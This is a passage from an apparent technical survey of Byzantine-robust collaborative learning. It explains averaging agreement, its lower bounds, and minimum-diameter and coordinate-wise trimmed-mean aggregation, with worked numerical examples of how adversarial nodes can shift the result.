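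$$K = \sup_{j,k \text{ honest}} \ \sup_{\theta} \ \| \nabla \mathcal{L}^{(j)}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) \| .$$

This is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. An algorithm solves *$C$-collaborative learning* if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$ and any attack, the final parameters satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\theta)^2 \le \delta^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\| \nabla \bar{\mathcal{L}}(\bar{\theta}) \|^2 \le (1+\delta)^2 C^2 K^2 .$$

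So the final gradient norm is at most about $CK$, which is 0.1 when $C = 0.02$ and $K = 5$. Longer training can make $\delta$ smaller, but the bound never drops below $CK$. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, a small gradient doesn't mean that the parameters are near the best ones.

Given any protocol for $C$-averaging agreement, the following algorithm solves $C$-collaborative learning:

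1. All honest nodes generate the same initial parameters from a shared random seed.
2. In iteration $t$, each node estimates the gradient of its own loss on a batch of its own data.
3. The nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients with $N = \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$. This reduces the diameter of the gradients by a factor of at least $t$.
4. Each node subtracts its resulting vector, times the step size $\eta$, from its parameters.
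5. The nodes run averaging agreement on the updated parameters with $N = 1$, which halves their diameter.
6. After $T$ iterations, a number fixed in advance, the nodes use the shared seed to pick one past iteration at random and return their parameters from it.

(Returning the last parameters may be more efficient in practice, but the proof covers only the random choice.)

Steps 3 and 5 together keep the models from drifting apart. If the agreement protocol is deterministic, the triangle inequality gives

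$$\Delta(\theta_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left( \Delta(\theta_t) + \frac{\eta}{t}\,\Delta(g_t) \right),$$

where $g_t$ stands for the nodes' gradient estimates. Each iteration halves the existing disagreement and adds a new amount that shrinks as $t$ grows. The diameter of the parameters therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

Once the honest nodes hold almost the same parameters, their true gradients differ by at most about $K$. If sampling noise is small, the averaging guarantee then lets an attacker shift the average gradient by at most about $CK$. As long as the true gradient is noticeably longer than this shift, a small step still lowers the average loss. The loss can't fall below zero, so this can't go on forever. In the proof, the average squared gradient norm over the run is at most about

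$$\frac{4\,\mathcal{L}_{\max}}{\eta T} + C^2 K^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is a bound on the initial loss. More iterations shrink only the first term.

If all honest nodes draw from the same distribution, $K$ is 0 and the nodes can skip the agreement on gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the nodes can then make the gradient norm as small as desired by running averaging agreement on the parameters once per iteration, with $N = 1$.

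The equivalence also runs the other way: nodes that can solve $C$-collaborative learning can use it to average vectors. Give node $j$ the loss

$$\mathcal{L}^{(j)}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\| \theta - x^{(j)} \|^2 , \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}^{(j)}(\theta) = \theta - x^{(j)} .$$

At any $\theta$, the gradients of nodes $j$ and $k$ differ by exactly $x^{(k)} - x^{(j)}$, so $K$ equals the diameter of the starting vectors. The gradient of the average loss at $\bar{\theta}$ is $\bar{\theta} - \bar{x}$, so its norm is the distance between the learned parameters and the honest average. The learning guarantee becomes

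$$\| \bar{\theta} - \bar{x} \| \le (1 + \delta)\, C \, \Delta(x)$$

in the root-mean-square sense, and a small enough $\delta$ also brings the nodes as close together as averaging agreement requires. The proof chooses $\delta$ using $\Delta(x)$, which real nodes wouldn't know, so this isn't a practical way to average vectors. Its use is in transferring impossibility results. If no protocol can average with a constant below some value, no learning algorithm can get its constant below that value either, even on these very simple losses.

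### How small the averaging constant can be

The lower limits all follow from a result that El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the *quasi-unanimity lemma*. By this lemma, if a node hears from only $q$ nodes, and $q - f$ of them behave like honest nodes that started with the vector $x$, then the node must output $x$.

To prove it, suppose that every honest node starts with $x$. The honest diameter is 0, so both conditions of averaging agreement allow no slack, and every honest node must output $x$. Now consider a node that receives $x$ from $q - f$ nodes and other vectors from $f$ nodes. Those $f$ nodes may all be Byzantine, and every node it hasn't received a vector from may also hold $x$. The node can't distinguish this from the unanimous case, so it must output $x$. Randomisation doesn't help, because the expected squared error must be zero, which requires the node to output $x$ with probability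 1.

With $f = 1$ and $q = 100$, a node that receives 99 copies of $x$ must ignore the remaining vector, even if an honest node sent it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that filtering outliers may discard minorities with very different views. The lemma shows that every protocol with a finite averaging constant discards the minority in this extreme case.

The asynchronous limit uses the construction described earlier, in which the Byzantine nodes imitate honest nodes at 0 while the adversary delays some of the 1s. Suppose 98 honest nodes start at 0 and two start at 1, so the honest average is 0.02 and $\Delta = 1$. The adversary delays one of the two 1s. Each node at 0 then hears from 100 nodes, counting itself, and 99 of them behave as if they started at 0, so by the lemma it outputs 0. The two nodes that started at 1 must end within $1/2^N$ of the others, so they also end near 0.

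As $N$ grows, the average of the outputs approaches 0, although the honest nodes started with an average of 0.02. So $C$ can't be below 0.02. In general, the construction has $q - 2f$ honest nodes at 0 and the other $h + 2f - q$ at 1, which gives

$$C \ \ge\ \frac{h + 2f - q}{h} .$$

This limit equals $2f/h$ when a node waits for $q = h$ messages, the most it can safely wait for. Waiting for fewer raises the limit. If nodes wait for 90 messages instead of 100, rounds finish sooner, but the smallest possible $C$ rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

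On a synchronous network, every node receives all $n$ vectors, so $q = n$ and the formula gives the earlier limit of $f/h$, which is 0.01 here.

The limits also apply to learning because of the equivalence. For $K = 5$, the best possible guarantee on the final gradient norm is about 0.05 with synchrony and 0.1 without it. A trusted server doesn't improve the asynchronous guarantee, because it also has to decide before the delayed vectors arrive.

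### Why more than two thirds of the nodes must be honest

On an asynchronous network, averaging agreement is impossible for any $C$ if $n \le 3f$. The smallest case has one Byzantine node and two honest nodes, which in this example start at 0 and 1. Each honest node can wait for only two messages, counting its own. The adversary delays the messages between the honest nodes, and the Byzantine node sends 1,000 to both.

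Here $q - f = 1$, so by the lemma a single copy of a vector is enough to force the output. Both honest nodes must output 1,000, or any other value that the attacker chooses. (The node that started at 0 must also output 0, for the same reason, so no protocol can satisfy the definition.)

The proof for larger networks is similar. If $n \le 3f$, there are at most $2f$ honest nodes. We split them into two groups of at most $f$ each, and the adversary delays all messages between the groups. The Byzantine nodes all send the same vector $z$. An honest node waits for $q \le 2f$ messages, so $q - f \le f$, and the $f$ copies of $z$ are enough to force its output.

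The condition $n > 3f$ comes from applying the earlier limit of one half to the messages that arrive. A node that waits for $n - f$ messages may receive $f$ Byzantine ones, which make up less than half only if $n - f > 2f$, or $n > 3f$. A trusted server on an asynchronous network needs $n > 3f$ for the same reason.

Just above this threshold, even the best possible protocol guarantees little more accuracy than agreeing on one arbitrary honest node's vector. Any honest vector is within $\Delta$ of the honest average. With 101 nodes, $f$ can be as high as 33, which leaves 68 honest nodes and a lower limit on $C$ of $66/68$, or about 0.97.

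### What the learning guarantee assumes

The guarantee of a final gradient norm near $CK$ depends on conditions that averaging agreement itself doesn't need. One is smoothness: there has to be a constant $L$ such that

$$\| \nabla \mathcal{L}^{(j)}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}^{(j)}(\theta') \| \le L \, \| \theta - \theta' \|$$

for all parameters and all honest nodes. Without it, bringing the parameters together need not bring the gradients together. For the loss $|\theta|$, which has a kink at 0, nodes at 0.001 and $-0.001$ have gradients 1 and $-1$, and moving them closer to 0 doesn't help. The algorithm also uses $L$ to set its step size, $\eta = \delta/12L$.

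$K$ must be finite too. This is a strong condition because the definition of $K$ covers all possible parameters. If two nodes have the losses $\theta^2$ and $2\theta^2$, their gradients are $2\theta$ and $4\theta$. The difference grows without limit as $\theta$ grows, so $K$ is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. Ordinary linear regression can have this problem when the nodes' inputs differ.

The nodes fix the number of iterations in advance, so they need upper bounds on $K$, the noise and the initial loss. Overestimating these quantities is safe but makes the run longer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the initial loss is usually easy to bound. In image classification, for example, every pixel has a limited range. The proof also requires that losses are never negative.

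The assumption about noise is the most contested. It requires that a gradient computed on one example have variance at most $\sigma^2$, that nodes sample independently, and that batches grow during training. With batches of $b$ examples, noise alone can give the honest gradients an expected squared diameter of up to $4h\sigma^2/b$, even when all nodes have the same data. If $b$ stays fixed, this spread never disappears, and an attacker can keep pushing the average in the same direction by up to $C$ times the spread, so the errors don't partly cancel over many steps as ordinary noise does.

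El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest using $t$ examples in iteration $t$ until the batch size reaches the order of $1/\delta^2$, then keeping it constant. Training takes on the order of $1/\delta^3$ iterations. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller requires about 1,000 times as many iterations and final batches 100 times as large. Each node therefore processes about 100,000 times as many examples.

Farhadkhani and colleagues call this shrinking variance a non-standard assumption and use momentum to avoid it. Each honest node sends

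$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_t .$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients, so the honest vectors move closer together without larger batches. But older gradients come from older parameters, so the momentum lags behind the current gradient. The proof has to balance these two effects by tying $\beta$ to the step size.

Their experiments support the need for such a measure. They trained image classifiers with 15 workers on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, with five Byzantine workers in each case. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced accuracy even when the server used a resilient averaging rule. With $\beta = 0.99$, the resilient rules reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. However, the theorem, including its guarantee of an arbitrarily small gradient, assumes that all honest workers have the same data distribution.

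When the noise doesn't shrink, $(f,\kappa)$-robustness alone can't rule out a lasting error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* gives an example with two honest nodes, no Byzantine nodes and a one-parameter model. The aggregation rule computes the average of the two gradients and then subtracts $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times their standard deviation. The subtracted term is the largest error the definition permits, and it always has the same sign, so training settles at the minimum of a shifted loss. The same example shows that heterogeneous data can cause a lasting error even without noise. Nobody would use this rule in practice, and a particular rule may do better than its $\kappa$ suggests.

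## Minimum-diameter averaging and its limit of fewer than one in six

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) can meet both kinds of guarantee, but it tolerates far fewer Byzantine nodes without a trusted server. A server that receives all $n$ vectors only needs an honest majority. Without a server, the nodes have to repeat the rule until their vectors are close together, and on an asynchronous network an attacker can prevent this once one node in six is Byzantine.

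### The rule on five vectors

A node that has received $q$ vectors applies the rule as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For every group of $q - f$ vectors, find the largest distance between two members.
3. Keep the group for which this largest distance is smallest.
4. Return the average of that group.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues point out in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) that several groups can tie in step 3. The upper bounds below hold whichever tied group the node picks.

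Suppose that a server expects one Byzantine node and receives five vectors. Four are honest:

$$x_1 = (0,0),\quad x_2 = (3,0),\quad x_3 = (3,4),\quad x_4 = (1,1).$$

The Byzantine node sends $z = (0,-3)$. The server has to compare five groups of four:

| Vector left out | Largest distance among the other four | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 7.62 | $(1.75,\ 0.5)$ |
| $x_2$ | 7.62 | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |
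| $x_3$ | 4.24 | $(1,\ -0.5)$ |
| $x_4$ | 7.62 | $(1.5,\ 0.25)$ |
| $z$ | 5.00 | $(1.75,\ 1.25)$ |

The server drops the honest vector $x_3$, keeps the Byzantine one and returns $(1, -0.5)$. The honest average is $(1.75, 1.25)$, so the error is 1.90, or 0.38 times the honest diameter of 5.

A more extreme vector would have had no effect. If the Byzantine node sends $(100, 100)$, every group that contains this vector has a diameter above 130, so the server keeps the four honest vectors and returns their exact average. To do any damage, the attacker has to send a vector that belongs to a group whose diameter is no larger than that of the honest group.

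### Why a surviving Byzantine vector does limited harm

At most $f$ of the $q$ received vectors are Byzantine, so at least $q - f$ are honest. At least one candidate group therefore contains only honest vectors, and its diameter is at most $\Delta$. Since the rule picks the group with the smallest diameter, the chosen group's diameter is also at most $\Delta$. In the example, the chosen group's diameter is 4.24 and $\Delta$ is 5.

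The chosen group also contains at least $q - 2f$ honest vectors, because at most $f$ of its $q - f$ members are Byzantine. If $q > 2f$, the group therefore has at least one honest vector. Any Byzantine vector in the group is within $\Delta$ of that honest vector, and so within $2\Delta$ of every honest vector. In the example, $z$ is 7.62 away from $x_3$, which is more than $\Delta$ but less than $2\Delta$.

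This is enough to bound the error when all $n$ messages arrive. The honest group and the chosen group then both have $h$ members. They differ in at most $f$ of them, because each Byzantine vector in the chosen group takes the place of one honest vector. When we subtract one average from the other, the shared vectors cancel. What remains is at most $f$ pairs, each made up of a surviving Byzantine vector and a dropped honest one. The two vectors in a pair are at most $2\Delta$ apart, so

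$$\| \mathrm{MDA} - \bar{x} \| \ \le\ \frac{1}{h} \cdot f \cdot 2\Delta \ =\ \frac{2f}{h}\,\Delta .$$

In the example, the only pair is $z$ and $x_3$. The error is exactly a quarter of the distance between them, and the bound is $2.5$.

This bound is tight, because an attacker can push the error arbitrarily close to it. Suppose $n = 101$ and $f = 1$, with 99 honest nodes at 0 and one honest node at 1. The Byzantine node sends $-0.99$. Leaving out the honest 1 gives a diameter of 0.99, while leaving out the Byzantine value gives a diameter of 1, so the server leaves out the honest 1 and returns $-0.0099$. The honest average is 0.01, so the error is 0.0199, just under $2f/h = 0.02$. If the Byzantine node had sent $-1.01$, the server would have discarded that value and made no error.

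### The resilience coefficient with a trusted server

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that MDA is an $(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging rule with

$$\lambda = \frac{2f}{n-f} \qquad \text{for every } f < n/2 .$$

Their proof applies the argument above to an arbitrary group of $n - f$ vectors, since any such group could be the honest one. The condition $f < n/2$ ensures that this group and the chosen one share at least one vector, which links the distances in the two groups.

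No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/(n-f)$, so MDA is always within a factor of 2 of the best possible coefficient. Two well-known alternatives are the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all received vectors, and Krum\*, which returns the received vector whose squared distances to its $n - f - 1$ nearest neighbours have the smallest sum. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive coefficients of at least 2 for both rules, for every $f$. With 101 nodes and one Byzantine node, these coefficients are about 2.00, against 0.02 for MDA. They are upper bounds, so some of the gap may come from the proofs. But Krum\* can't average out the differences between honest nodes, because it returns a single received vector.

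The coefficient enters the earlier bound on training time through the term $\lambda^2 h$, which represents the extra steps an attack adds. For MDA this term is $4f^2/h$, so with the number of honest nodes fixed, ten Byzantine nodes add about a hundred times as many steps as one does.

A rule that tolerates Byzantine nodes up to half of the total can still be inaccurate below that limit. Once more than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, $\lambda$ exceeds 1, and the guarantee is weaker than that of returning an arbitrary honest vector. With 50 Byzantine nodes out of 101, $\lambda$ is 1.96.

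An older guarantee for MDA compares the noise with the gradient instead of comparing the error with $\Delta$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) restates the condition, which comes from El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault:

$$\frac{\sqrt{8}\, f}{n-f}\ \sigma \ <\ \| \nabla \mathcal{L} \| ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an honest gradient estimate and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the true gradient. With 101 nodes and one Byzantine node, the noise can be up to 35 times as large as the gradient. With 15 nodes and five Byzantine ones, it has to stay below about 0.71 times the gradient. The condition eventually fails near a minimum unless the noise shrinks along with the gradient. The inequality that defines $\lambda$ holds regardless of the noise, although noise still increases $\Delta$ and so the error it permits.

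### When some messages don't arrive

On an asynchronous network, a server that waits for only $q \le h$ messages can miss honest vectors because of delays as well as because of the selection. In the worst case, the chosen group consists of $f$ Byzantine vectors and $q - 2f$ honest ones, so it lacks $h + 2f - q$ of the honest vectors. The kept honest vectors are on average within $\Delta$ of both the missing ones and the Byzantine ones. The Byzantine vectors are within $2\Delta$ of the missing ones. Weighting these distances by the sizes of the three sets, El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain an error of at most

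$$\alpha\Delta, \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha = \frac{(h+2f-q)\,q + (q-2f)\,f}{h\,(q-f)} .$$

For $q = n$ this reduces to $2f/h$. For $q = h$, it simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{2f}{h} + \frac{f}{h-f},$$

which is about $3f/h$ when $f$ is small. The first term comes from the $2f$ missing honest vectors and the second from the $f$ Byzantine vectors that took the places of honest ones.

An attacker can achieve this too. In the earlier example with 98 honest nodes at 0 and two at 1, the Byzantine node imitated a node at 0. Against MDA, it can do better by sending $-0.99$ to everybody while the adversary delays one of the two 1s. Each receiver then has 98 zeros, a single 1 and the value $-0.99$. It must drop one of these 100 values, and it drops the 1 because that leaves the smallest diameter. The remaining values average $-0.01$, but the honest average is 0.02. The error is therefore 0.03,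 which is 1.5 times the lower bound of 0.02.

For a trusted server with $n > 3f$, one application of the rule is the end of the matter.

### Repeating the rule without a server

Without a server, the nodes apply MDA in every round of exchanges, which only leads to agreement if the honest diameter keeps shrinking. The proof by El-Mhamdi and colleagues compares the outputs of any two honest nodes, each of which has kept $q - f$ vectors. In the worst case, $f$ of these are Byzantine and $q - 2f$ are honest. (If fewer Byzantine vectors survive, the proof counts some honest ones as Byzantine, which can only weaken the bound.)

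Each of the two nodes has kept vectors from at least $q - 2f$ of the same $h$ honest nodes. If $2(q - 2f) > h$, the two groups of kept vectors must share at least one honest vector.

Honest nodes send the same vector to everybody, so the honest vectors that both groups share cancel when we subtract one sum from the other. Each group has at most $h + 2f - q$ honest vectors that the other lacks. We can pair these off between the two groups, and the vectors in each pair are at most $\Delta$ apart.

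*The Byzantine vectors are close together.* A Byzantine node can send unrelated vectors to the two receivers, so these vectors need not cancel. But each group has diameter at most $\Delta$ and contains the shared honest vector, so any Byzantine vector in one group is at most $2\Delta$ from any Byzantine vector in the other.

Adding up the pairs and dividing by the size of the groups gives

$$\| y^{(1)} - y^{(2)} \| \ \le\ \frac{(h + 2f - q) + 2f}{q-f}\,\Delta \ =\ \frac{4f + h - q}{q-f}\,\Delta .$$

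With seven nodes and $f = 1$, for example, each node waits for six messages and keeps five vectors, at least four of them honest. There are only six honest nodes, so the groups kept by any two honest nodes share at least two honest vectors, and each group has at most two honest vectors that the other lacks. If we pair these off, the two honest pairs add at most $2\Delta$ to the difference between the groups' sums, and the Byzantine pair adds at most another $2\Delta$. The averages are therefore at most $4\Delta/5$ apart, so each round removes at least a fifth of the disagreement.

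When nodes wait for as many messages as they safely can ($q = h$), the factor becomes $4f/(n-2f)$, which is below 1 exactly when $n > 6f$. The two groups already share an honest vector when $n > 5f$, but if $5f < n \le 6f$, the remaining vectors can differ too much for the diameter to shrink.

Nodes could wait for fewer messages and still agree if $q > (h + 5f)/2$. With 101 nodes and one Byzantine node, 53 messages are enough. But the proof then guarantees a reduction of only about 2% per round, compared with 96% when nodes wait for 100 messages.

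The nodes don't know how far apart they are, so they fix the number of rounds in advance. To halve the diameter $N$ times, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run $\lceil N \ln 2 / \tilde\varepsilon \rceil$ rounds, where $1 - \tilde\varepsilon$ is the factor above. For ten halvings, this takes 35 rounds with seven nodes and eight rounds with 101. Eight is more than necessary, because with 101 nodes each round shrinks the diameter by a factor of almost 25, so three rounds would be enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that, for any fixed $N$, a single round is enough once $f$ is sufficiently small relative to $n$.

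### One Byzantine node among six

The limit of $n > 6f$ is a property of the rule itself, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with an attack that works for every $n \le 6f$. In the case $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, the honest nodes start at

$$-1,\quad -1,\quad 0,\quad 1,\quad 1 .$$

Each node waits for five messages, including its own, and keeps four values. The adversary treats the nodes differently depending on where they are:

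- To the two nodes at $-1$, the Byzantine node sends $-1.96$, and the adversary delays one of the messages from the nodes at 1. These nodes receive $-1.96, -1, -1, 0$ and $1$. Dropping the 1 leaves a diameter of 1.96, while dropping $-1.96$ leaves a diameter of 2. So they drop the honest 1 and return $(-1.96 - 1 - 1 + 0)/4 = -0.99$.
- To the two nodes at 1, the Byzantine node sends $1.96$, and the adversary delays one of the messages from the nodes at $-1$. By symmetry, these nodes return $0.99$.
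- The node at 0 receives nothing from the Byzantine node and all five honest values. The smallest possible diameter is 2, and several groups tie. If the node averages the results of the tied groups, it returns 0.

After one round, the honest values are $-0.99, -0.99, 0, 0.99$ and $0.99$. The diameter has fallen by 1%, and the attacker can repeat the attack on these values. After 35 rounds, the diameter is still about 70% of its original value.

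Fixing a larger number of rounds in advance doesn't help, because for any such number the Byzantine node can choose values close enough to $-2$ and $2$ to prevent the diameter from halving even once. With $-1.9996$ and $1.9996$, the diameter falls by only 0.01% per round. The values must stay slightly inside the range because the two groups would tie at exactly $-2$.

The Byzantine value is never far from the values that a node keeps. The attack works because this value adds to the group on the receiver's own side, so the nodes at $-1$ keep no value above 0 and the nodes at 1 keep none below 0.

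### Removing delays or conflicting messages

The attack on six nodes relies on both delays and sending different values to different nodes. A synchronous network removes the delays. With $q = n$, the contraction factor becomes $3f/(n-f)$, which is below 1 when $n \ge 4f + 1$. Tolerating one Byzantine node then requires five nodes instead of seven.

With four nodes, an attacker can still keep the two outermost honest nodes apart without delaying any messages. If the honest nodes are at $-1$, 0 and 1, the Byzantine node sends $-1.97$ to the first, $1.97$ to the last and nothing useful to the middle one. The node at $-1$ must keep three of the four values $-1.97, -1, 0$ and $1$, so it drops the 1 and returns $-0.99$, as before.

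The nodes can also prevent conflicting messages, by using *reliable broadcast*, a protocol that stops a sender from getting different vectors accepted by different honest nodes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention that this would make MDA more resilient and call the combination RB-MDA. The contraction argument shows how much it could help on an asynchronous network:

- Both nodes now choose $n - 2f$ vectors from the same $n$, so each group has at most $2f$ vectors that the other lacks.
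- We pair these off, which gives at most $2f$ pairs. If both vectors in a pair are honest, they are at most $\Delta$ apart.
- Each Byzantine vector occurs in at most one pair and adds at most another $\Delta$ to the distance in it. All the pairs together therefore add up to at most $2f\Delta + f\Delta = 3f\Delta$.

With reliable broadcast, the factor falls from $4f/(n-2f)$ to $3f/(n-2f)$, which is below 1 for $n > 5f$. With six nodes, one of them Byzantine, disagreement would shrink by at least a quarter per round. However, the protocol needs extra messages, and this argument still doesn't extend MDA to the general limit of $n > 3f$.

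### Why the nodes have to average what they keep

Cambus and colleagues prove that nodes that select a compact group may still never converge if they return the group's geometric median instead of its mean. In one dimension, where the geometric median is the ordinary median, a single Byzantine node among 101 can keep the honest nodes' values apart forever.

Suppose that 50 honest nodes are at 0 and 50 are at 1. The Byzantine node sends 0 to the nodes at 0, and the adversary delays one of the 1s sent to them. They receive 51 zeros and 49 ones, and whichever value they drop, the median of the remaining 99 is 0. The adversary does the reverse to the nodes at 1, which receive 51 ones and 49 zeros and stay at 1. No honest node has moved, so the diameter is still 1 in the next round. If the nodes return the mean instead, those at 0 move to between 0.48 and 0.50 and those at 1 to between 0.50 and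 0.52. The two groups receive almost the same values, and changing a few values moves the mean only slightly but can move the median from 0 to 1.

The mean is still not the better target for learning in every respect. Cambus and colleagues also trained models on ten clients with differing data, one of which was Byzantine, and found that methods based on the geometric median tolerated reversed gradients better than the known methods based on the mean, including MDA. To make the geometric median converge, they had to replace the minimum-diameter selection with a different one.

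### The averaging constant

Repeating the rule costs accuracy, because every round can move the honest average by up to $\alpha$ times the current diameter. Each round leaves at most $1 - \tilde\varepsilon$ of the diameter, so the movements form a geometric series, as in the earlier example with halving. Summing it, El-Mhamdi and colleagues obtain the averaging constant $C = \alpha/\tilde\varepsilon$. For an asynchronous network with $q = h$, it simplifies to

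$$C = \frac{f\,(3h - 2f)}{h\,(h - 5f)} .$$

When $f$ is small compared with $h$, $C$ approaches $3f/h$. The lower limit for any asynchronous protocol is $2f/h$, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues call MDA asymptotically optimal up to a factor of $3/2$. As the number of nodes approaches $6f$ from above, however, $h - 5f$ approaches 0 and the constant becomes large. With one Byzantine node, the values are:

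| Nodes $n$ | Diameter left after one round, at most | $C$ for MDA | Lower limit $2f/h$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 2.67 | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 57% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 36% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 21 | 21% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 101 | 4% | 0.031 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

With 101 nodes, almost all of the error comes from the first round, which can move the average by $0.030\Delta$. With seven nodes, the first round can move it by $0.53\Delta$, and the diameter shrinks so slowly that the bounds for all rounds add up to five times as much. Under this guarantee, the nodes could agree on a vector $2.67\Delta$ away from the honest average. Adopting the vector of any single honest node would limit the error to $\Delta$, but the nodes can't safely do this because they don't know who is honest.

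For learning with $K = 5$, the bound $CK$ on the final gradient norm is about 0.16 with 101 nodes and 13.3 with seven.

The 2.67 figure may be too high. The proof assumes that the attacker can push the average as far as possible in every round while also shrinking the diameter as little as possible, and a single attack might not be able to do both. If four honest nodes are at 0, two are at 1 and the Byzantine node sends $-0.99$, all honest nodes agree on about $-0.2$ after one round. The honest average is 0.33, so the error is 0.53. The true worst case for seven nodes is therefore between 0.53 and 2.67, and even the lower end exceeds the limit of 0.33.

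El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using seven nodes with $f = 1$. Their MDA-based method converged along about the same path as plain averaging. But they ran the experiments to measure overhead, so the result doesn't show how well seven nodes withstand an attack.

The constant is smaller in a synchronous network, where $C = 2f/(h - 3f)$. With one Byzantine node, $C$ is 0.67 for seven nodes and 0.021 for 101, against lower limits of 0.17 and 0.01. For large $n$, MDA's constant is within a factor of 2 of the best possible, as it is with a trusted server.

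Waiting for fewer messages on an asynchronous network increases the constant $C$, though not dramatically at first. If 101 nodes wait for 90 messages instead of 100, $C$ rises from 0.031 to 0.156, not far above the lower limit of 0.12.

The constant depends only on the proportion of Byzantine nodes, not on the total number of nodes or the dimension of the vectors. It is the same for seventy nodes with ten Byzantine as for seven nodes with one. This matters for systems that grow while the share of Byzantine nodes stays about the same. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024), which studies reinforcement-learning agents that train together without a server, requires an averaging constant that stays bounded. Its implementation meets this requirement by repeating MDA for a set number of rounds.

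## Coordinate-wise trimmed mean with a trusted server

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean (CWTM) never compares whole vectors. For each coordinate, the server sorts the $n$ values it received, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest. If $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ are the sorted values of coordinate $k$, then

$$\mathrm{CWTM}_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} v_{(j)} .$$

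This makes the rule simple and, in one dimension, as accurate as any rule can be. With many dimensions it loses accuracy because it can drop a different honest node's value in each coordinate.

### One coordinate, then a full vector

Suppose $n = 7$ and $f = 2$. Five honest nodes send 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, whose average is 5, and two Byzantine nodes send 50 and 60. The server drops 2, 3, 50 and 60 and returns the average of 4, 6 and 10, about 6.67. The plain mean would be 19.3.

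The server trimmed both false values, but they still changed the result. Because they were the two largest values, the server dropped the two lowest honest values and none of the highest. Any two values of 10 or more would have had the same effect. Raising an input never lowers the trimmed mean, so 6.67 is the highest output this attacker can get. The lowest is 3, which the attacker gets by sending two values below 2.

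When vectors have several coordinates, the server repeats this for each coordinate. We can reuse the five vectors from the earlier example of minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which are the honest $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$, $(3,4)$ and $(1,1)$ and the Byzantine $(0,-3)$, with $f = 1$.

- The first coordinates are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3. The server keeps 0, 1 and 3, whose average is 1.33.
- The second coordinates are $-3$, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The server keeps 0, 0 and 1, whose average is 0.33.

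The output $(1.33, 0.33)$ is 1.01 away from the honest average $(1.75, 1.25)$, while MDA's output was 1.90 away. If the Byzantine node instead sends $(100, 100)$, which has no effect on MDA, CWTM returns $(2.33, 1.67)$, an error of 0.72. Extreme values are the best attack against CWTM. The most damaging vector here is something like $(100, -100)$, which causes an error of 1.09.

### Every surviving value lies between two honest values

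CWTM limits the damage from up to $f$ Byzantine nodes because every surviving value lies within the range of the honest values in its coordinate. This is immediate for a surviving value $v$ sent by an honest node. If a Byzantine node sent $v$, at most $f - 1$ of the other values are Byzantine. The server dropped $f$ values at least as large as $v$ and $f$ values at most as large as $v$, so each group contains at least one honest value, and $v$ lies between the two.

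The average of the survivors therefore also lies in the honest range, even though some of them may come from liars. If the two liars in the first example both send 9, the server keeps 4, 6 and a false 9. A false value that survives can't be larger than the honest 10.

At least one value has to survive, which requires $n - 2f \ge 1$, or

$$n \ge 2f + 1 .$$

With $n = 2f$ the server would drop everything. CWTM therefore tolerates as many Byzantine nodes as any rule can.

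### Similar rules

Several other rules also work on sorted values or drop extreme inputs. On the seven values 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 50 and 60, with $f = 2$, they give these results:

| Rule | Values that it averages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 4, 6, 10 | 6.67 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Trimmed midpoint | 4, 10 | 7 |
| Mean around the median | 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5 |

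The *coordinate-wise median* is the most extreme form of trimming, since it keeps only the middle value (or the middle two, if $n$ is even). It satisfies the range property and can be computed without knowing $f$, but it discards most of the honest nodes' values. In the earlier case of 50 honest nodes at 0, 50 at 1 and a Byzantine node that sends 0, the median of all 101 values is 0, while the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ is 0.495, close to the honest average of 0.5.

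The *trimmed midpoint* drops the same values as the trimmed mean, then averages only the smallest and largest remaining values. It does not account for how many nodes sent each value. If 98 honest nodes are at 0, two are at 1 and the Byzantine node also sends 1, the trimmed midpoint is 0.5, while the trimmed mean is 0.0202 and the honest average is 0.02.

The *mean around the median*, which Farhadkhani and colleagues also analyse, averages the $n - f$ values closest to the median. It keeps more values than CWTM does but lacks the range property. Suppose the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a liar sends $-0.9$. The median is 0, so the rule drops the 1 and keeps the $-0.9$, giving an average of $-0.18$, which is below every honest value.

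CWTM can keep a node's first entry and drop its second, whereas MDA keeps or drops each node's whole vector. CWTM's output can therefore combine entries from different nodes into a vector that resembles none of them.

### Three honest vectors and an output outside their triangle

Suppose that three nodes send

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1),$$

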